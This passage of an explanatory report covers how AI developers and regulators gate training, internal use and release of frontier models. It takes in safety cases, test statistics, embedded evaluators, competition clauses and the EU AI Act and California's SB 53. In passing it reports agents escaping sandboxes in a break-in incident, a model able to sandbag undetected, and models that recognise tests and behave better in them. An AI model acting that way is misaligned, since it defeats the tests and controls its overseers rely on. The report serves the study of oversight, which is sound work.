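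| Access to a command line and saved logins | A person has to carry out the model's suggestions | Write new threat models for misuse and accidents, then test the model with these tools in isolation |
| Ten hours of computation per task instead of one | Testers gave the model as much opportunity as an attacker would | Repeat the ability tests at the new limit |
| A weaker filter, after complaints about false alarms | The filter blocks nine in ten dangerous requests | Attack the new filter and recalculate the remaining risk |
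| Sale to anyone with a bank card | The developer knows its customers, and few are criminals | Describe the new attackers, study the new groups affected, and check that staff can handle more alerts |

Not every change needs a full assessment. Weakening a filter doesn't change the model's abilities, so staff can reuse the earlier results on what the model can do. They can reuse very little after more RL, because training can change skills and habits that nobody meant to change.

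Small changes can also add up. In the earlier hospital example, the developer would tolerate 0.4 successful attacks a year, and customer vetting and a filter together brought the figure down to 0.24. If the filter blocked eight in ten attempts instead of nine, the figure would be 0.28. If the developer kept the better filter but stopped vetting customers, it would be 0.36. Either change alone would be acceptable, but both together would bring the figure to 0.42. Somebody has to keep a running total, because two teams could each correctly approve their own change and still put the company over its limit.

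OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and by 29 September had added an appendix to its system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. In ChatGPT and Codex, Astra may pause a suspicious task and ask for a review. If an always-on agent did the same, the user might be asleep when the request arrived, or might approve the task without remembering what the agent was doing. A review of such a product should test whether people still make good decisions under those conditions.

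OpenAI also built GPT-6 Cyber, the security model in the first section's Linux example, and gave it a separate system card. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained the model to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds in 99.93% of bait tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is about one violation in 1,400 tests instead of one in 18. OpenAI also required approved network addresses for the riskiest tools. New training had produced a more dangerous specialised model, and OpenAI reviewed its ability, behaviour and access again instead of relying on the approval for Astra.

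An incident can refute an assumption even if the developer has changed nothing. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI's sandboxes could not hold its strongest models. Astra had not been involved, but OpenAI still revised its safeguards because it had relied on similar defences. In general, an incident should reopen every assessment that depends on the assumption it refuted, including those for other products. Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that a blocked attempt should also count as an incident. A developer that waits for an attempt to succeed will learn about the weakness later, after more harm has been done.

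Changes outside the company can also be a reason to reopen the question. Somebody may publish better scaffolding that makes an old model more capable, or a new jailbreak that works on many models. OpenAI says it watches for better ways to draw out a model's abilities and reassesses its tests as needed. A fixed review date could help staff catch changes they had overlooked.

If a new review of a hosted model goes badly, the developer can restore an earlier version or restrict access, but it can't do this for weights it has already published. Other people can train the published model further, connect tools, spend more on each task and remove the filters, and anyone can use the result. In effect, the developer has approved all five changes in the table on the first day, so it should test for them before publication as far as it can.

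### Rules for approving changes

If every small change needed a full review, developers would delay useful repairs or relabel their changes to avoid it. Regulators of AI models, medical devices and nuclear power stations have all faced this problem, and they decide in different ways which changes can go ahead without a full review.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI say that, as a rough rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 10²⁵. This rule helps to settle who has legal duties, and it spares small companies that make minor adjustments. It would be a poor trigger for a new safety review, because someone can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of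 that computation, and giving it access to a command line takes no training at all.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already fully assessed. Broadly, a model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different route to serious harm, the model does not score meaningfully higher on relevant tests, and no known difference is likely to increase the risk.

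This is much closer to what a safety gate needs, because it compares the models themselves. GPT-6.1 Astra would presumably have failed the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, since it was both more capable and more deceptive. But a new version that had the same test scores and had become more deceptive without anyone noticing could still qualify for the lighter assessment. The quick tests therefore have to measure behaviour as well as ability.

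The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

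Suppose a company sells software that finds broken bones in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from a new scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of images and raises no more false alarms than before. If the new version finds only 93%, the company cannot use the plan to release it. Because the company sets the pass mark before anyone sees the result, it is much less tempted to accept a disappointing score.

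An AI developer could treat its filters this way, for example by deciding in advance that staff can replace a filter if the new one blocks at least as many attacks on a secret test and outside testers cannot break it within a week. The method works less well for the main model. The X-ray software has one job and doctors can check its answers, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and retraining it for one can affect others that the plan did not cover. The FDA also has to authorise a manufacturer's plan, whereas an AI developer may be the only one to approve its own.

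The US rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets nuclear power station operators make certain changes without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, unless a change meets any of eight criteria. For example, an operator needs approval if a change would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident that engineers have already analysed, could create a different type of accident, or departs from the established method used for the safety analysis.

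The question about new types of accident suits AI well. A programming assistant that gains a command line can delete a customer's files by mistake, which was impossible when it only suggested code. That is enough to require a full review, even if nobody can yet estimate how often it would happen. The rule about methods is also useful. For Astra, OpenAI replaced several older tests, some because models had become too capable for them and one partly because a label in the test environment gave away part of the answer. These were good reasons, but a developer could also change tests to get an easier one. If a change of method triggered an outside review, the reviewers would check the reason for it.

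The nuclear rule relies on an existing safety analysis detailed enough for engineers to work out what a new pump will do. Nobody can list a general-purpose model's possible failures in the same way (see the section on threat models). An AI developer cannot say with confidence that a month of RL increases risk only minimally, because it does not know the risk it started with. Until it does, it should normally retest the main model's abilities and behaviour after further training, but it can use a quicker review for changes to separate filters and permissions.

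## What evidence is enough to pass a gate, and who decides?

Reviewers need a record of why people thought a model was safe enough to judge whether a change makes it less safe. Engineers in other industries keep this record in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI has proposed for RL runs. The person who decides whether the argument is good enough usually works for the company that wants to go ahead.

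### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Good test results and a list of procedures that staff followed don't make a safety case by themselves, because they don't explain why the model is safe enough.

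Suppose a developer wants 20 programmers to try a new model for four weeks on a copy of the company's code. (The figures are invented.)

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Objective, or main claim | If the model tries to send code out of the company, it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding |
| Argument | To succeed, the model would have to get through the network barrier and also escape the notice of a monitor |
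| Evidence | Strong models got through the barrier in 1 of 100 attempts, and the monitor missed 2 of 100 staged thefts |
| Scope | This version of the model, 20 programmers, four weeks and no internet access |

Multiplying 1% by 2% gives 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, which is within the objective. A good reviewer then looks for reasons the argument could be wrong. The multiplication assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but a model capable of getting through the barrier might also know how to switch off the monitor. In that case the chance of success is 1%, ten times the limit. The new model might also be better at breaking out than the models that tested the barrier, or the staged thefts might have been cruder than a real one. Finally, the claim covers only a single attempt. If the model made 50 attempts, even a 0.02% chance on each would add up to about 1%.

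Buhl and colleagues sketch a larger safety case for a model on general release. The objective is for the model to have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model lacks certain abilities, so it could not cause such an event even if it tried. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the computation used in pretraining. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim it would be sufficient for a real model.

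A safety case also has to justify the developer's own rules. A company that shows its model is below every capability threshold in its framework still has to explain why models below those thresholds are safe.

Writing out an argument makes it easier to find the weak step. METR (2026) reviewed the case about the danger from automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and its framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

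### The objection from safety engineers

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI researchers have adopted the name but left out much of the method. If so, the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI.

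The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. In the tradition that followed, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers concentrate on the decision to deploy, when the developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, argues that its engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step in the argument.

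Feakins and colleagues also find faults in published AI examples. One gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A low score on a hacking test might support that claim, but only if someone explains why the test covers the skills an attacker would need. Another paper proposes a separate safety case for pretraining, which could hide how a decision in one phase creates a danger in the next. The same paper implies that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for weaker systems, but Feakins and colleagues suggest that they may matter more for powerful ones.

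The Hugging Face incident supports this last point, because what one OpenAI team had noticed never reached the people who let evaluations resume. A safety case limited to the model and its sandbox would have missed that failure, however good its tests were.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers know a lot about how a particular alloy behaves under stress, whereas AI developers often cannot tell which training decisions produced a habit. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine. It would still be worth keeping, since investigators could use it to find out which RL environments had rewarded cheating. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before RL runs partly answers the criticism, because the safety argument would start well before release.

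Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They share his worry about what engineers call "paper safety", where staff write the safety case to confirm a decision they have already made.

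### What can testing prove?

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests that found no failures. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials.

If a model fails each task independently with probability p, the chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. When it does complete all n, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would make that result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

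After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. It needs about 30,000 such trials to lower that bound to 1 in 10,000. Each failure raises the number of trials required.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after n trials | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
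| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

The estimated risk in the code-theft example is higher when we use the upper bounds instead of the raw results. With 1 failure in 100 attempts, the barrier's true failure rate could be as high as 4.7%. With 2 in 100, the monitor's could be as high as 6.2%. If both were that high, the model would have a 0.29% chance of success, nearly three times the limit. The developer would therefore need more trials, even if it had resolved every other doubt.

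Developers also have to count every trial. If a model fails once in 10,000 tasks on average, a test of 30,000 tasks will show no failures 5% of the time. A team that runs the whole test ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one result with no failures, and could mislead by reporting only that one. If staff repair the model after a failure, they have a new version and must start counting again.

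The trials must be independent too. A team might write 300 scenarios and use a program to reword each one 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends on the scenario and hardly at all on the wording, those 30,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 300. The bound is then close to 1%, a hundred times higher than 30,000 independent trials would give.

Trials without a catastrophe can never provide enough evidence on their own to rule out the rarest disasters. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to support Buhl and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10 million per year by observation alone. It therefore has to argue indirectly, for example by showing that the model lacks an ability needed to cause the catastrophe, or that several independent safeguards would all have to fail first.

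### When the model recognises the test

The bound does not apply to real use if the model behaves differently during tests. Suppose the model completes 30,000 trials without a failure, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 3,000 trials are informative, so the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The developer may also underestimate how often the model recognises a test, because the model can recognise one without writing that it has.

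In April 2025, OpenAI's framework listed sandbagging among the dangers that needed more research. By September 2026, Astra could sandbag undetected when instructed to, though this does not show that it does so unprompted. Kaplan acknowledged that there is also reason to doubt the better alignment scores of larger Claude models, because the models may recognise when they are being tested.

Weak elicitation can give the same false reassurance even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose a model can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks with good tools and enough time, but only 15% with the poor tools testers give it. If the warning level is 30%, the model passes. Running ten times as many trials would only make the 15% estimate more precise. Astra's refusals similarly hid some of its ability on its laboratory test.

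Developers can check how reliable their safety tests are. METR (2025) lists the evidence that Anthropic used in a pilot risk report that year, including trials with "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. If auditors who do not know about the flaw find it in 17 models out of 20, the developer knows that its audit misses some serious problems. However, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Anthropic also used the behaviour of models already in service as evidence. If a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of test tasks but 1% of real ones, staff should stop relying on that test.

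### When can a closed gate reopen?

Developers have published more about when they would stop than about what would let them resume. For a model with Critical capability, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a halt "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Critics call this circular because OpenAI has not published the standard. Even if OpenAI followed its process perfectly, outsiders would not know what it had achieved. Critics made the same complaint when OpenAI restored internal access to its long-running model after a replay test without a published pass mark.

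The charge of circularity is a little too strong. A private standard can be demanding, and the reasoning is circular only if the same people write the standard after seeing what the safeguards can do. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened unless the company publishes the standard before testing the safeguards. OpenAI's wording also contains a loophole, since "specified" could mean written down but not yet built. However, the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during a Critical model's development, so relying on a plan would be hard to defend.

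The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a threshold for a dangerous ability from a threshold for acceptable risk once safeguards are in place. Companies define the dangerous abilities in some detail but describe acceptable risk in general phrases, such as Amazon's "appropriately mitigate the risks". Security is a partial exception, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's published levels of protection against theft. The Forum's members are still working out how to verify safeguards and how to decide which risks are worth accepting, and the Forum thinks the decision about risks needs public discussion.

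Alaga and Schuett propose a stricter threshold for resuming than for stopping. In the earlier example, a training run stopped when staff counted more than 5 attempts to get round restrictions in 100,000 tasks. Suppose the repair does nothing and the true rate stays at 6 per 100,000. A developer that can resume with a count of 5 or fewer has a 45% chance of passing by luck, compared with about 2% if the count must be 0 or 1. Alaga and Schuett do not say how good the safeguards must be for each dangerous ability, so a developer would still have to set those numbers itself.

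*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published by the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, presents methods and proposals for making thresholds consistent. With consistent thresholds, a company that stopped for a given result could expect its competitors to stop for the same one. Consistent thresholds alone would not settle when a company could start again.

The best defence of vague commitments is Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He argues that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough rules early, try them out and improve them, much as they do with products. He suggests that critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they list, and eventually resolve, the important open questions.

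OpenAI has not done well by that measure on this question. It left the Critical standard open in April 2025, when it had no Critical model, and announced one in September 2026 while still rewriting the framework. It has since made some progress, saying in its September proposal on training that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. The approach Karnofsky defends would require OpenAI to publish the conditions for reopening before the next halt, even if it has to revise them afterwards.

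### Who decides inside the company?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and approves the company's threat models, so long before a release decision it helps determine which harms staff look for. Executives can overrule the group. The introduction to OpenAI's 2025 framework calls the board committee's role "oversight", which could mean anything from blocking a release to being told about it afterwards.

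Executives can act quickly and see confidential information, which is useful when an agent is escaping, but they also have commercial reasons to let work continue. A company could make their decisions easier to judge by publishing how often they rejected the advisory group's recommendations and whether they wanted more caution or less.

Suppose three of the managers who could veto an RL run under OpenAI's September proposal each have a 70% chance of spotting a serious fault. If they judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is only 2.7%. But if they all read a report that leaves the fault out, they will probably all miss it. Missing information was a large part of the trouble in July, and adding more approvers does not fix it. Reviewers need access to evidence beyond the documents that the training team gives them.

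### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei called on every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes them as third-party teams with continuing, employee-like access who would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess both training and finished models. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators.

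Anthropic gave a team of six from METR employee-level access in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic also said that an evaluator must be independent of the company, have sufficient access, be free to publish, and have enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned.

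OpenAI set out its own principles for outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The most detailed terms published for each company differ considerably.

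| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from protected subjects | OpenAI approves employees in advance, and Apollo must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
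| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

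Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These details come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an investigator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and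 that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

The assessors' tasks are nonetheless useful. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, while Transluce looks for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. Apollo will test four claims:

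- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Together these claims come close to a safety case. The last is especially important because, if monitors cannot detect the reasoning, finding no subversion in tests or internal use proves much less.

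Access is of limited use to outside assessors if they don't have time to review what they are given. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. It also reports that METR's new assessment at OpenAI will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope.

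Anthropic's terms have problems too. Only METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. Protecting secrets can also mean withholding evidence. METR is not allowed to see a model's architecture, which could affect how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

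Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to act as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. Accenture's staff might do excellent work, but the firm sells Claude to its clients and could lose business if it reports that Claude is unsafe.

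Even the best of these terms give evaluators a right to investigate and publish, but not to stop a run. Publication can change a decision if it comes early enough. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, whereas Apollo's team will be there for four months. An evaluator can influence such a decision only if it has already started work and the company must hear its view before deciding. For a gate, a short written opinion from METR or Apollo on the day of the decision might be more useful than a thorough report in the spring.

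### What if competitors are less careful?

A decision-maker at one company also has to consider what other companies will do. OpenAI's framework has a clause, described in the first section, that lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. The argument for such a clause is the Frontier Model Forum's point that a fixed standard can hold back a careful developer.

The argument has some force. In the hospital example, once a rival's unfiltered model has raised attacks to 0.9 a year, a strict filter on OpenAI's model protects almost nobody and causes trouble for honest customers.

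Now suppose the rival installs a filter that blocks nine dangerous requests in ten. The risk should fall to 0.36 attacks a year. But if OpenAI's weakened filter blocks only six in ten, the criminals can switch to OpenAI's model, and the figure will be 0.54 instead. A company that lowers its safeguards because of a rival therefore needs a rule for raising them again. It also needs someone else to check the comparison, since it would be judging both its competitor's safeguards and the effect of weakening its own.

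When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, it removed an unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its decision to pause now depends partly on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors. An unconditional pledge strongly signals caution, but if only one company keeps it, that company may fall behind while others develop the dangerous technology anyway.

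In his November essay, Amodei argues more broadly against pausing. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices attract good staff and customers, which pushes competitors to adopt the same practices. He thinks this works best when the responsible company is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

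On thezvi, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. A promise to stop after a change of belief is much weaker than a promise to stop after a particular test result, because outsiders can't tell when someone's beliefs have changed. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's effort to lead encourages others to race.

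Anthropic had changed an earlier commitment too. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced the old promise and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed warning tests, which were still missing.

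As Karnofsky argues, companies have good reasons to revise rules they wrote before they understood the problem. But a rule gives outsiders little assurance if the company can change it just before following it becomes expensive. Voluntary restraint does happen. Anthropic postponed a training run in late 2026 although it had made no unconditional pledge to do so, and OpenAI paused several times that year. But each company chose when to stop and what would count as ready. Amodei himself says nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators throughout the industry.

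## What does the law require at each stage?

The main laws in force on frontier models in Europe and the United States are the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Both require developers to deal with severe risks and report on them. Neither requires government approval before a developer trains, uses or releases a model, although the European Commission can act against a dangerous model on the EU market.

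The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. A company that does not sign the code must show compliance some other way. The last column of the table contains proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which are not law anywhere.

| Stage | EU AI Act (in force) | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | California's SB 53 (in force) | Amodei's proposals |
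|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the computing threshold | Confirm a safety framework within four weeks of that notice | Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Assess the risks when training starts; regulators could block the run |
| During training | Assess and reduce severe risks, and keep the model secure | Run lighter tests at planned points | Follow the framework's rules on protecting unreleased weights | Admit embedded evaluators |
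| Internal use | Probably nothing, if the model never reaches the market | Count internal use as part of the life of a model meant for the market | Follow the framework's rules on internal use, and send risk summaries to the state | Assess the risks first; wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve its successors |
| Release | Evaluate the model and document the results | Complete a full risk assessment and send a report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a report no later than the day of release | Pass mandatory outside tests; regulators could block the release |
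| After release | Report serious incidents | Repeat the assessment when circumstances change | Report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Disclose serious incidents |

### Which models do the laws cover?

Both laws use training computation as their main threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the EU presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of California's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

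The California threshold may already be too high. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were below it. If Anthropic counted training the way the statute does, those models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

The EU has the opposite problem. The experts who led drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU threshold within a few years.

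### Before and during training

Under the EU's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. The developer's duties apply from then through all later development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

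A developer that signs the Code has to plan "trigger points" for lighter tests and justify its choices. It can base these points on time, computation, the stage of development, who has access or what the model can reach. For example, it might test a model each time the computation used in pretraining doubles, after every week of RL, and before connecting the model to the internet. If a result is worrying, the developer must assess the model more broadly or deeply, or carry out the full assessment early.

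This flexibility is useful because RL can change a model greatly with little extra computation. But the developer chooses the points at which to run the lighter tests, and these tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The Code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

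A company doesn't have to finish any of this before training begins. If it notifies the Commission on the first day of a four-month run, it has four weeks to confirm its framework, so up to a quarter of the training could be over by then.

SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, but the law doesn't require a risk assessment at that point. The closest requirement is that the developer's framework describe how the developer protects unreleased weights.

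SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have set an earlier gate by requiring developers to have protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol before they began the initial training of a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it focused on the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He signed SB 53 a year later, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two.

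SB 1047's conditions for training covered security and shutdown procedures, which a developer can test before the model exists and without forecasting what it will be able to do. The shutdown condition looks better in hindsight, because OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an escaping agent's job in September 2026.

### Internal use

California deals with internal use more directly than the EU does. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The developer must also follow the framework, so its commitments are legally binding.

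The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident of certain kinds, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage.

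These rules do not create a firm gate. SB 53 does not define "extensively", and a summary may arrive months after staff start using the model. A company can also rewrite its framework. Suppose the framework forbids extensive use of a model until monitors catch 95% of staged sabotage, and they catch only 90%. On a plain reading of the law, the company could lower the required rate to 90%, begin using the model extensively, and publish the change and its reasons up to 30 days later.

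OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to comply with both California's SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI applies it to models it has released and, "in some cases internally", to the risk that a model evades oversight. SB 53 gives that risk only as an example of the dangers of internal use, so the law also covers others, such as an employee using a model to plan an attack. OpenAI addresses malicious insiders in its *Preparedness Framework*, but it does not name that document as its framework under SB 53.

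Outsiders learn little about how developers use their models internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's reports to regulators. But California keeps the summaries about internal use confidential and exempts them from its public records law.

In the EU, the main duties fall on companies that place models on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital also exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the Act may not have covered it.

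### Release

The Code's strictest requirements apply at release. Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that this part of the Code went far beyond the industry practices of the time. The signatory must also send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards before release, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

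This rule comes closer than any other in force to a safety gate as defined in the first section. But the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the part outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as this report, so OpenAI could publish Astra's on launch day. SB 53 doesn't require the results to meet any threshold, so a company could report a serious risk and still release the model, as long as its own framework allowed it and it did not mislead anyone.

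### After release

Signatories of the EU Code have two days to report that a model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

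OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its agents on 20 July 2026. If the model involved had been covered by both sets of rules, the reporting deadline would have been 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. The California deadline would have applied only if the incident qualified. Because nobody was injured, that would have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, which would have been open to dispute.

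The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has had much stronger powers than California. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require new safeguards. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, though a recall won't remove copies of published weights from other people's computers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

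According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the EU guidelines treat further training by the original developer after release as part of the same model's lifecycle rather than as a new model. The one-third computation rule described earlier applies only to other companies that modify the model.

### New York and Illinois

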